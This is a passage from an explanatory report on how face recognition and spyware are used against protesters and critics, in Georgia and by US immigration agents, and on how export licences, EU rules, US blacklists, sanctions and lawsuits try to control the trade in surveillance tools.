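- An operator points a camera at one person and searches the database for that face.
- Staff load a list of people in advance, and the system alerts them when a camera picks one up.

The system can search civil registry photographs, so it can identify people with no police record. The 2018 contract allowed 30 officials to use it at once, and the 2024 contract removed the limit. The newest version arrived in June 2025, months after the fines began, so the police must have made the first identifications with an older version or another tool. Human operators also do much of the surveillance. The Institute for Development of Freedom of Information, a Georgian watchdog, reviewed 20 hours of footage and concluded that operators were manually following and zooming in on individuals.

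The ministry says it fines people only when a crowd is too small to justify closing a road. It said it bought its first 30 new cameras to replace damaged ones and to ensure "effective security of protest actions". GYLA, the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association, reports that the request for them followed damage to 115 cameras in the first week of protests. The damage explains the need for new cameras but not their 45-times optical zoom. In one clip GYLA released, a camera follows a protester and zooms in on the papers he is reading.

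In February 2025 Georgia's parliament allowed officials to photograph people, take their fingerprints and record their voices to identify those who had committed minor offences. The Social Justice Center accepts that this created a formal basis for using face data, but argues that the practice is still unlawful because officers at the protests could have asked for identity papers. The Democracy Research Institute's *Biometric Surveillance and Tracking in Georgia* (2026) finds the legal basis too vague to meet the standards of the European Court of Human Rights, because it consists largely of ministerial orders.

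Few institutions are left to test these arguments. The data protection regulator opened two inspections in February 2025, but the institute says the regulator never gave a substantive response to the lawyers who had asked it to act. Parliament abolished the regulator from 2 March 2026 and handed its work to the state's financial auditor. GYLA says judges usually do not ask whether an identification was lawful. In the one case still open, the Constitutional Court agreed on 30 July 2026 to review the ban on face coverings, according to the European Network of Ombudsmen's *Constitutional Court Accepts Public Defender’s Constitutional Complaint for Consideration on Its Merits* (2026).

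More accurate face recognition would not have helped many of the people fined. Luka and another protester, Medea Turashvili, do not dispute that they were there, but both say they only stepped onto a road that others had already blocked. The police treated a correct match as proof of what they had done, although it only showed who they were.

The fines have kept some people at home. A lecturer whom AlgorithmWatch calls Nino learned of hers from a court two and a half months after the protest. The authorities froze her bank accounts five months after the hearing. She paid through crowdfunding and gave up the daily protests. Hundreds and perhaps thousands of people were still gathering every evening after 580 days, according to AlgorithmWatch's report, so its claim that surveillance broke the protest movement is too strong. Its interviewees also had other reasons to stay away, including the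 higher fines, the seizure of the funds that had helped pay them, and the threat of jail. The cameras made those penalties credible, because anyone in the crowd could now expect to be punished.

### The United States: agents with a phone app

Since 2025, American immigration agents have used a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify, which lets them photograph someone in the street and search government databases from their phones. ICE had previously limited face recognition to ports of entry and certain investigations, such as those into child sexual exploitation, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 that agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times.

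Agents also scan people who object to their work. Federal records that Bloomberg reviewed show agents pulling images while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations* cites local activists who say ICE agents around Minneapolis told at least seven US citizens that they were recording them with face recognition. It also reports that agents there used Clearview AI, a commercial service with more than 50 billion images taken from the open internet. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), a critical commentary, calls the technology integral to the Minnesota operation, in which federal agents made about 4,000 arrests.

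The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs ICE, says that the app operates under "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on data. But according to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan, and the department keeps the image for 15 years even if they are citizens. The department's last known policy said that a face match may not be the sole basis for enforcement. The *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups, accuses ICE of ignoring this rule and treating the app's result as definitive proof of immigration status.

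In February 2026, people who had observed immigration raids in Maine brought a class action accusing agents of scanning their faces and number plates, according to Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters*. In July, three other observers sued, with EPIC as a co-plaintiff. They say DHS illegally recorded them and then cancelled their membership of its trusted traveller programmes, which speed up border checks, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026).

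Federal records document the use of the app on protesters, so that claim has the strongest level of evidence. The retaliation is still an allegation. The Maine court records make it more plausible by showing that information in ICE's files can reach border screening, but the observers still have to show that their own scans did so and caused them to lose their status.

### Who sells the systems

According to SIPRI, face recognition began with US government funding, but most advances since the 2000s have come from civilian firms. The same kind of software that unlocks a phone can search a crowd, so suppliers often sell to both shops and police. The Spanish company Herta markets one crowd-scanning product to governments, sports venues and retailers. The Israeli firm Corsight AI sells to banks and shops, and the Israeli military has reportedly used its technology in Gaza. The American firm Clearview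 AI has supplied Ukraine's armed forces. It has also supplied ICE under a September 2025 contract listed in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. SIPRI names China as a leading supplier of such tools to police forces around the world.

A government can combine products from several countries, as Georgia has. Its cameras include at least 251 from the Chinese company Dahua. These can find a face and estimate age, sex and mood, but that is only the first of the four steps, and other software has to supply the name. The Japanese firm NEC announced in 2017 that it had provided a system that checks camera images against a watchlist. Biometric Update's *Georgia's surveillance cameras under scrutiny amid anti-government protests* reports that NEC technology also reached Georgia's airport and border posts in 2023 through a programme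 funded by the EU, which the protesters want Georgia to join. Polyface comes from Papillon, a Moscow company, and uses an algorithm from another Russian firm, 3DiVi.

Face recognition used to identify protesters is the form of AI misuse that most resembles the spyware trade, because a company sells a product to a foreign police force under contract and continues to provide upgrades and training. Papillon's 2018 contract provided for Russian staff to train the ministry's operators. Switzerland, Ukraine, Japan and the United States have sanctioned the company, but such sanctions do little to stop a Moscow firm from selling to Georgia.

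Face recognition software can also put the government that buys it at risk. Eto Buziashvili, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warns that a hostile supplier could program the software to ignore its own spies, or use the archive to map activists and officials. There is no confirmation that Russia has obtained Georgian data. Biometric records can also outlast the government that collected them. Buziashvili points to Afghanistan, where the Taliban inherited US-built systems and used them to find people who had worked with the Americans.

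Harrison and Wisniak raise the possibility that a government could also identify its citizens in photographs of demonstrations abroad by matching the photographs against its own identity records, but they don't document a case. They also cite a May 2025 contract for face recognition equipment for Istanbul's police, worth 5.7 million lira (about $148,000), as an example of Turkey's growing cooperation with China against Uyghur exiles. The contract shows that the police bought the equipment but not that they meant to use it against Uyghurs, and the article Harrison and Wisniak cite is about Turkey's crackdown on protest.

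Export law has mostly not restricted this trade. EU guidelines exclude ordinary surveillance cameras from the licensing rule for covert surveillance tools, and SIPRI found no evidence that a July 2024 US proposal to require licenses for exporting crowd-scanning systems took effect.

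## How export licences for surveillance tools work

An export licence is a government permit that a company must obtain before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Governments' lists of the exports that need a licence leave out most face recognition systems, but they have covered spyware and phone interceptors for more than a decade. Those tools are therefore the best test of whether licences can keep repressive technology away from governments that misuse it.

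Export control lists cover dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military or security uses. Surveillance tools fit this category poorly. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, Bromley and Maletta (2025) of SIPRI describe them as "single-use" because companies design them only for police and intelligence agencies.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose a company in an EU country agrees to sell a foreign police force an IMSI catcher, a device that imitates a mobile phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it, which lets the police identify and track their owners and intercept their calls. The name comes from the IMSI, the identity number on a SIM card.

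1. The company compares the device with the control list. IMSI catchers have had an entry since 2012, so this one needs a licence if its technical features match. A device that does a similar job but falls short of the technical standard may not.
2. The company applies to its own government, not to Brussels. It describes the device, its performance, the quantity and the value, and names the buyer, the end user and the intended use. The buyer and the end user can differ, for example when a trading firm buys on behalf of the police.
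3. Officials assess the risk. They consider what the police force is likely to do with the device, whether it might pass the device on, and how the country treats its critics.
4. Officials grant or refuse the licence. In many countries the company can challenge a refusal in court, where the government may have to show that the risk was real.
5. If they grant it, officials can attach conditions on how the police use the device and who may operate it.

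EU governments tell one another about the export licences they approve or refuse, so officials in one country can find out whether another has already turned a sale down. Licence conditions are hard to enforce because, once a device is in a foreign police station, the exporting government depends largely on the buyer to report honestly or let inspectors in.

### The list that 42 governments share

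The export control list entries for surveillance tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996. Its 42 participating states include the United States, Russia, India and almost all EU members. Any of them can propose a change to the lists, but all must agree before it takes effect. The arrangement is not legally binding, so each government writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

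Before 2012 the list covered surveillance products only if they used or broke strong encryption. Since then the participants have added five kinds of tool.

| Added | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Mobile interception equipment | Imitates a phone mast or Wi-Fi hotspot to spy on nearby phones |
| 2013 | Internet surveillance systems | Analyse traffic on a network, search it for a person's details and map their contacts |
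| 2013 | Systems for intrusion software | Create, deliver or control spyware |
| 2019 | Communications monitoring software | Helps police analyse data that phone and internet companies hand over |
| 2019 | Digital forensics tools | Get past a device's lock and copy its contents |

Agreement on new entries has reportedly become harder since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Membership is also limited, since Israel and China do not take part. Korzak (2025) counts this among the arrangement's built-in weaknesses in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*.

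In SIPRI's survey of the industry, Bromley and Maletta found 43 spyware makers in 18 countries, 11 of them in Israel. All but two, both Chinese, are in countries that apply the Wassenaar list, either as participants or, like Israel, by copying it into national law. That count probably overstates how well the list covers the industry, because SIPRI had fewer sources on China and Russia, and Korzak notes that Israel's controls on intrusion software are looser than the Wassenaar text. Even so, the survey suggests that Wassenaar membership matters less than it seems. Most known spyware makers already work under a licensing system, so much depends on what their governments approve.

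### The dispute over intrusion software

The 2013 entry on spyware caused more trouble than any other. It defines intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection by a device's monitoring tools, or to defeat its protections, in order to extract or change data or take control of the device. The controls apply to the systems that create, deliver and command such software.

Security researchers objected because they use the same techniques to protect people. A company may pay penetration testers to break into its network and find weaknesses before a criminal does, and the testers' tools are more useful if they avoid detection. Researchers who discover a flaw in a product may also need to send a working demonstration to its maker, which is often in another country. If they had to wait for a licence, the flaw would stay unfixed for longer.

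In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the entry. Companies, researchers and campaigners called them too broad, and the government dropped them the same year. It then went back to the other Wassenaar states and won changes in 2016 and 2017 that exempt reporting software flaws and responding to cyber incidents. The United States adopted the amended controls in 2021, eight years after the original agreement. Korzak argues that during much of this time the debate over cybersecurity muted the human rights concerns behind the entry.

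The researchers had a good case, because a security tester and a secret policeman may use nearly identical programs. The users differ in whom they attack and whether that person has agreed, which a definition based on how software works cannot capture. The exemptions do not mention penetration-testing tools or exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), so the status of both remains partly unclear, and some governments appear to require licences for advanced versions. Official counts of licences for "intrusion software" may therefore mix spyware with ordinary security products, and nobody outside the licensing offices knows in what proportion.

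### The EU's rule on repression

The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation places more emphasis on what a tool is for. It defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural ..." through their data. Some of these are on the EU's control list, which includes the five Wassenaar categories.

For unlisted items, Article 5 adds a catch-all control, which requires a licence because of an item's likely use or user. It covers cyber-surveillance items that "are or may be intended" for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. A government can apply this control by telling a company that it needs a licence. A company that learns of such a use through its own checks must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

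The rule depends heavily on what a company admits to knowing. An exporter that reads that its customer's police have hacked journalists has grounds for suspicion, but it can say it did not know the police would use its product in the same way. Article 5(3) therefore lets each EU country pass a stricter law that applies as soon as the exporter has grounds to suspect misuse. SIPRI counted five countries with such laws in October 2024. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists nine, plus part of Belgium. Several of these laws are older than SIPRI's count, so the increase may partly reflect better record-keeping. Germany, France, Spain and Greece, all among the EU's largest exporters of surveillance tools, have not passed one.

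By September 2025, Bromley and Maletta knew of no reports that any government or company had used the Article 5 notice. Governments rarely publicise individual licensing matters, so a few uses may have gone unnoticed, but four years without a known case suggests that the rule does little. One reason may be that companies have to report facts that could lose them a sale. Germany's export office warns in a leaflet that a company may not ignore obvious signs, because "passivity does not protect", but the regulation does not require companies to look for risks.

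Officials must also take human rights into account for all cyber-surveillance items, listed or not. Article 15 refers them to the EU's common rules on arms exports, under which governments must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the item for internal repression. In April 2025 the EU extended those rules to items that might "facilitate" repression. This matters for surveillance because police can use an interceptor to find a critic, even though the device itself injures no one.

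Officials in EU countries deciding on a dual-use export only have to take the arms export rules into account, so they can weigh the risk of repression against other considerations. The official guide to those rules was written with weapons in mind and does not explain how to judge the risks of a surveillance tool. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has a firmer rule. Since 2015 its government has had to refuse licences for internet and mobile surveillance goods if there is reason to believe the recipient will use them for repression.

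In 2020 the US Commerce Department changed its rules so that officials can consider human rights concerns, particularly about surveillance and censorship, when they review a licence application for any item. This gives them wider grounds for refusal but does not require licences for more exports. The department can separately require licences for sales to a particular foreign buyer by adding that buyer to its Entity List.

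### What the EU's figures show

The EU publishes more about surveillance licences than most governments do. Bromley and Maletta compiled the following figures from European Commission reports. The 2022 figures count applications, while those for earlier years count licences.

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile interception equipment | 168 | 31 | 96 | 216 |
| Internet surveillance systems | 8 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
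| Systems for intrusion software | 16 | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| Communications monitoring software | not yet listed | not yet listed | 6 | 28 |
| Digital forensics tools | not yet listed | not yet listed | 1 | 1 |
| Refusals, all kinds | 34 | 81 | 35 | 37 |

Only 14 of the 27 member states supplied data for 2022. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, but the gaps make it risky to compare years.

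More recent figures come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). In 2024 member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations. Telecommunications interception accounted for 233 of them and intrusion software for 18. Governments issued 293 licences and refused 13, compared with 330 issued and 20 refused in 2023.

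Refusals fell from nearly two-thirds of reported decisions in 2019 to about 4 per cent in 2024. Officials may have become more lenient, or companies may have stopped applying for licences they expected to be refused. Differences in what governments report could also explain the fall. Sweden, for example, has reported refusals to the Commission while withholding information about approvals, which makes a government look stricter than it is. The totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

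EU governments reported only two licence applications for digital forensics tools in 2021 and 2022, although SIPRI found at least 15 companies in the EU that supply them. One reason may be that many products do not meet the technical standard in the control list. Sweden's export authority has suggested another in the case of MSAB, a Swedish company whose products can bypass a phone's passcode and copy its messages, photos and location history. It says such tools may fall outside the definition of cyber-surveillance items because they are not specially designed for covert use. Police who use them on a seized phone are not spying on its owner in secret, but they can still read its contents.

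### Human Rights Watch's requests to 27 governments

The Commission's figures don't show which tool went to which country. The regulation calls for public information on applications by item, issuing state and destination, and on the decisions. In January 2024 the Commission issued guidelines that split this information into four spreadsheets: applications by type of tool, applications by destination, total approvals and total refusals. A reader may learn that a member state had applications for spyware and applications for sales to Azerbaijan, but not whether any application was for both, or whether officials approved it. The spreadsheets give a euro value only for refusals, so the public can see how much European companies lost in blocked sales but not how much they earned from approved ones.

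For Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), researchers sent freedom of information requests to the licensing authorities of all 27 member states and to the Commission. They asked for the data governments had already supplied for the annual report, and appealed most refusals. Seven countries sent documents. Eight authorities, two of them for Belgian regions, said they had no such exports to report. The other 12 requests were refused or, in France's case, not answered.

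Some of the refusals are hard to justify. The Netherlands declined to release data that its own ministry had published in another version. The Netherlands and Slovenia both asked the Commission how to reply to Human Rights Watch, then copied its suggested wording almost word for word. The Commission also turned down the request it received, partly because governments had sent it the data through an encrypted system.

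The researchers could still reconstruct some sales from the documents. Bulgaria had listed approvals by destination, which the Commission's template does not ask for. Its data show that one or more companies exported intrusion software, telecommunications interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. In 2023, Poland received applications for only one type of tool, telecommunications interception systems, and refused none. It must therefore have approved that type of tool for every destination on its list, including Rwanda.

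Both buyers, Azerbaijan and Rwanda, have a record of spying on their critics. Researchers had documented Azerbaijan's surveillance of journalists and civil society before the Bulgarian exports, and a group of investigators found substantial evidence that the country was a customer for NSO's Pegasus spyware. Human Rights Watch says Rwandan authorities have used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017.

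The governments' own records confirm the Bulgarian and Polish approvals, but nothing shows what happened to the equipment afterwards. The data do not include the names of companies, products or end users. Circles, a surveillance firm affiliated with NSO, has a licence to export from Bulgaria until 2028, but there is no evidence that its products went to Azerbaijan. The study shows that officials approved sales to governments with bad records, which is a failure of caution, but it does not trace any act of repression to a licence.

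Bulgaria's economy ministry replied that it does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments and has "zero tolerance for abuses". It would not discuss the sales to Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy. Poland's ministry said that several agencies had examined the risk that Rwanda would use the goods to violate human rights and had found none. A duty to consider human rights is limited because officials can carry out the review, approve the sale and never publish their reasons. The ministries and security services that the researchers contacted in Azerbaijan and Rwanda did not answer.

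The Commission defended its separate spreadsheets by saying that so few companies exported these items that fuller data might identify them. SIPRI found just one spyware maker in Austria and one in Luxembourg, so a public record of a spyware licence from either country would indeed point to a particular firm. But Britain and Switzerland publish data detailed enough to pick out licences for surveillance tools, which suggests that governments can tolerate that risk. EU lawmakers also chose to require figures by item and destination, knowing that the report would be public.

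### What licences achieve

Licensing creates records that would not otherwise exist. A company has to tell its government what it is selling, to whom and for what purpose, and those records can become public years later. Human Rights Watch could identify the Bulgarian and Polish exports only because both countries required licences for them. Journalists have used similar requests for records to trace European sales of IMSI catchers.

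The 42 Wassenaar states and at least 22 others use the same technical descriptions of the tools they are worried about, so officials in different countries can compare licence refusals and know that they are discussing the same product.

Exporting without a required licence can also lead to prosecution, even when nobody can prove what the buyer did with the goods. EU countries reported 270 breaches of dual-use rules in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and imposed 144 penalties. Those totals cover all dual-use goods, including chemicals and machine tools, so they do not show whether any surveillance company paid a fine.

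Most of these benefits depend on a government that wants to use them. According to a news report that Bromley and Maletta cite, Greece admitted licensing the export of Predator, a rival to Pegasus, to Madagascar. Halim (2026) argues in *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA* that weak EU controls leave the trade with the Middle East and North Africa largely unchecked. The approval figures are consistent with that argument, but they cannot show how many approved sales were dangerous.

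Without a public register of export licences, even basic facts can be in dispute, such as whether a company holds one. In 2019 Novalpina Capital, an investment firm that had bought into NSO, said that NSO held export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, but both governments denied it.

Some companies respond to export controls by moving. After the Wassenaar states added intrusion software to their control list, the maker of FinFisher reportedly shifted its work on the product to offices in countries outside the arrangement. Others stayed and complied, and one EU manufacturer of network surveillance systems even saw an advantage in the controls, because a company that its government licenses may also win that government's political and economic support. That support is a worrying side effect for dissidents in the buyer's country.

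### Sales that need no licence

Export law developed around physical goods that pass through customs. Software can cross a border as a download, and officials may need digital forensics skills to prove that it did. Smaller countries often lack those skills. The problem is greater with "software as a service", because the program stays on the vendor's servers and the customer logs in and receives only the results. Some spyware and other surveillance tools appear to be supplied this way.

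Whether giving foreign users online access to a surveillance tool counts as an export depends on how each government interprets its own law. One government may treat access to controlled software as equivalent to sending a copy, while another may see no export because no copy moved. A seller can then choose the country whose interpretation suits it. The EU is working on common guidelines for electronic transfers that should cover cloud computing, and SIPRI has urged it to examine how member states treat surveillance tools that companies offer online. Foreign users also access hosted AI models online.

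Export licensing covers hackers for hire even less. They break into a target's email or phone themselves and sell the contents to a state or company, so the client may never receive a controlled tool. Since 2015, Germany has required licences for some services, namely technical support for surveillance tools that companies have already exported. Swiss law requires firms that provide security services abroad to notify the authorities, and this may cover hacking for a foreign state.

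Most sales within the EU need no licence either. EU governments require licences for a few highly sensitive items sent to another member state, but the five kinds of surveillance tool are not among them. A European Parliament inquiry reported in 2023 that some EU governments had used spyware against critics and opponents of the ruling parties. Foreign police can also receive surveillance equipment or training as EU aid, and the European Ombudsman has twice found that EU bodies did not properly assess the human rights risks of such projects.

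Face recognition and social media analysis software monitor people openly, and the controls mostly leave them out. The Commission once proposed licences for biometric tools, but industry and some member states resisted. But its 2024 guidelines on Article 5 mention face and emotion recognition as technologies that may call for vigilance, so the article's catch-all could apply to a system designed for covert use.

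The EU AI Act bans some AI systems, such as those that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The ban covers placing such a system on the EU market, putting it into service in the EU, and using it. On that wording, a European company could build a banned system solely for a foreign police force and sell it abroad, unless the dual-use rules required a licence. If the company instead ran the system for the foreign client from an EU office, the ban would probably apply, because that would count as use. The Act may therefore be stricter about services than about exports, whereas licensing rules are usually stricter about exports.

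### The 2026 evaluation

The Dual-Use Regulation requires the Commission to evaluate how well the regulation works, including Article 5. The European Commission (2026) announced on 25 June that it had begun the evaluation. The public could comment through the Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* from 23 July to 15 October. According to *EU Dual-Use Regulation 2026–2028 Evaluation Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), the formal evaluation period lasts until September 2028, so any new law is probably years away.

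MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission thinks changes may be necessary to address new security threats while reducing the administrative burden on business. Human Rights Watch wants exporters to carry out and publish thorough risk assessments, and governments to disclose the exporter, end user, destination, value and outcome of every application. Meeting those demands would add to the paperwork that the Commission hopes to cut.

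The EU can control more surveillance tools without waiting for Wassenaar. In September 2025 the Commission for the first time added items to the EU list that the international groups had not adopted, and it could do the same for a new kind of spyware without Russia's consent. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes additions in the most recent update for chipmaking, advanced computing and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), but none for surveillance tools.

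## Blacklists, sanctions and lawsuits against spyware firms

An export licence covers one sale, and the seller's own government decides whether to grant it. Blacklists, sanctions and lawsuits apply to the company itself, and they can reach a firm that operates entirely abroad. The United States has gone furthest with these measures, mainly against NSO, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, and Intellexa, a group of companies in several European countries that sells the rival spyware Predator.

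### How each measure works

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive US goods, software and technology only under licence. The department added NSO and a smaller Israeli spyware firm, Candiru, in November 2021. It set a "presumption of denial" for both, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021), so officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. In July 2023 the department added Intellexa and its affiliate Cytrox, which developed Predator.

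The rule applies to suppliers, so an American company that sends NSO a server without a licence breaks US law, as does a foreign reseller that passes on American equipment. A listing does not freeze the firm's money, stop Americans from buying its products or prevent it from selling to police forces elsewhere. Fidler (2024) points out in *Sanctions for Spyware* that US rules also do not count using software on someone else's servers as an export, so a listed firm may still be able to use American programs online.

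Treasury sanctions are more severe because they freeze the target's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. Many international payments in dollars pass through American banks, so a sanctioned person may struggle to pay suppliers or receive money from customers even outside the United States.

Treasury used these powers against Intellexa twice in 2024, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. It sanctioned two people and five companies in March, and another five people and one company in September. Those sanctioned included Sara Hamou, a specialist in offshore companies who provided managerial services to the group, and Andrea Gambazzi, who owned a firm that processed its payments. An export rule applies to products, so it probably wouldn't have covered either of them.

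In February 2024, the State Department added visa bans for people involved in misusing spyware. The bans can also cover their immediate families. In April, the department said it had taken steps against 13 people but did not publish their names, so banks and customers could not know whom to avoid. Fidler thought the bans were a good first step but lacked the financial penalties and reputational harm of full sanctions.

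Executive Order 14093, which President Joe Biden signed in March 2023, bars federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments, for example against activists. Agencies may still use products that pose neither risk, agency heads can grant temporary waivers, and the order does not bind state or local police. The order gives spyware firms a reason not to sell to repressive governments, because they risk losing the chance of a federal contract if they do.

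The EU's measures target governments that buy surveillance technology. Its sanctions on Iran, Belarus and Myanmar bar companies from supplying certain equipment for monitoring phone and internet traffic without permission from a national authority, which must refuse if it has reason to think the government would use the equipment for repression. The sanctions also forbid companies to provide interception services to those governments. This covers vendors that keep the software on their own servers, a case that export licensing may miss. But the bans apply only to countries that the EU has already sanctioned. They would not have stopped the Bulgarian and Polish approvals of exports to Azerbaijan and Rwanda that Human Rights Watch found, because neither country faces such a ban.

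### The Chinese face recognition firms

The United States put AI companies on the Entity List before it added spyware makers. In October 2019 the Commerce Department listed eight Chinese technology firms, together with police bodies in Xinjiang, over the mass detention and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs. The firms included the face recognition specialists SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the speech recognition company iFlytek. They belong on the middle step of the attribution scale, as contractors to the state, based on a US government finding that no court has tested.

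The listing made it harder for some of them to raise money. Megvii never completed the Hong Kong share sale it had applied for that summer. SenseTime postponed its sale in December 2021, after the Treasury separately barred Americans from investing in it, but went ahead before the end of the month and raised about $740 million. Hikvision's revenue, however, rose from about 58 billion yuan (US$8 billion) in 2019 to more than 92 billion yuan (US$13 billion) in 2024.

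Some firms also kept their access to American chips. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek had rented time on advanced Nvidia processors and that SenseTime had bought restricted components through intermediaries. A listing limits only what a firm may receive, so it did not stop Dahua from selling abroad. Dahua's cameras are among those that now film protesters in Georgia.

No public evidence shows that the listing forced police in Xinjiang to give up a face recognition system. It seems to have raised costs without changing what the firms sold or to whom. The firms had a huge home market, a supportive state and time to find other suppliers. A spyware maker that depends on foreign customers and lenders is easier to hurt.

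### What happened to the spyware firms

NSO got into financial trouble soon after its blacklisting. In November 2021 the credit rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on about $500 million of debt. That month the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. According to evidence from a 2025 trial, NSO lost about $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024.

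The listing was not the only cause of this. It came less than four months after the revelations about the list of 50,000 phone numbers, and Apple sued NSO in the same month as the listing. Israel's cut may have lost the company more customers than any shortage of American servers did. However, Israel acted just after Washington had embarrassed it, so the listing's main effect may have been to push Israel into tightening its own rules.

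Pegasus remained in use despite these measures. NSO told a court that Pegasus accounted for "100 percent of NSO's sales in 2025", according to a filing quoted in the repost *WhatsApp disrupted spear phishing attempts*. In October 2026, weeks before Serbia's parliamentary elections, researchers reported finding it on the devices of prominent critics of the government. The confirmed and suspected targets included a university rector who backed the country's protests and a prosecutor who had investigated a Trump-linked property development (Otto, 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*). NSO says it sells only to governments, so a state customer is very likely responsible.

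The sanctions' effect on Predator is harder to judge. Intellexa kept selling the spyware after the first sanctions, which is one reason Treasury imposed more in September 2024. Shortly before that second round, researchers had found signs of likely new customers in Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and the United Arab Emirates. In 2025 Predator's use appeared to slow, but researchers at the security firm Recorded Future still found it in Iraq and probably Pakistan, and a group of servers in Mozambique stayed active until at least late June. The slowdown is the best sign that the sanctions worked, but the researchers cautioned that Intellexa had changed how it names its internet domains, which may have hidden some of its activity.

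Spyware firms are also hard to identify from corporate records. Messieh (2024), in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, mapped 435 linked entities in 42 countries for the Atlantic Council. Candiru changed its registered name four times between its founding and 2020. All four changes came before the US listing, so they were routine for the company rather than a way to evade sanctions. In 2025 an American investment firm reportedly bought Candiru's business for about $30 million and moved it into a new company with a new name.

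Treasury's sanctions partly counter such manoeuvres because they extend automatically to any company in which sanctioned people together own at least half, whatever its name. The sanctions cover a company that the same people control through a relative or a trusted associate only if Treasury finds out and names it. Officials said Intellexa had built its "opaque web of corporate entities" to avoid accountability.

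### Reversals in Washington

On 30 December 2025 Treasury took Hamou, Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz, a top Intellexa executive, off the sanctions list. A US official told Reuters that this was a normal administrative step after the three had asked for reconsideration, and that they had shown they had taken measures to separate themselves from Intellexa. Sanctions are supposed to end when people change their conduct, so the decision may have been right, but Treasury published no evidence of such a change. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told The Record that the public deserved to see the evidence, since Intellexa's spyware had targeted US officials of both parties. Treasury kept the other four people and the six companies on the list that day.

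The executive order has also lost some of its force. In September 2024 ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli-founded rival of NSO. Within weeks the government paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order. During the pause, an American private equity firm bought Paragon, and in January 2025 WhatsApp told about 90 people, some of them journalists, that attackers had targeted them with Paragon's spyware. ICE lifted the pause at the end of August 2025.

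Reviving the contract did not necessarily break the order. American ownership reduces the risk that a foreign government controls the tool, and Paragon said it had ended its work for Italy, where activists were among the targets. The order lets agencies count it in a firm's favour when it cuts off a customer that abuses its product. But ICE, whose officers have scanned protesters' faces, did not publish its reasoning, so the order now relies on the judgement of one of the agencies most likely to use such tools. The order appears to remain in force, since the Trump administration has announced no repeal.

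NSO also changed owners. In October 2025 it confirmed that American investors had bought a controlling stake for tens of millions of dollars, and it later made David Friedman, Donald Trump's former ambassador to Israel, its executive chairman. A month after the sale, NSO asked a court to suspend an order against it, partly because the order would prevent the US government from using its products (Starks, 2025, *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*). This was an odd argument from a company on a US blacklist, and it suggests that the new owners hoped for American customers.

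They had not got NSO off the blacklist by the following summer. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) still described the company as blacklisted on 8 June 2026, and there were no reports of its removal by early December. Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026) quotes John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab as saying that month that NSO was doing "an amazing job" of showing why it should stay sanctioned.

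Other possible listings have stalled. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Starks (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call on Treasury to sanction hackers-for-hire* that in September a bipartisan trio of US lawmakers urged Treasury to sanction three hack-for-hire groups in India, whose alleged targets include the wife of a Republican Senate candidate. Lawmakers also asked the Commerce Department to blacklist the Indian firm Appin, according to Techdirt. The administration decides whether to grant these requests.

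### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

A company can sue a spyware firm without a government's approval. In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices, and WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued that October. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) covers the case from then on.

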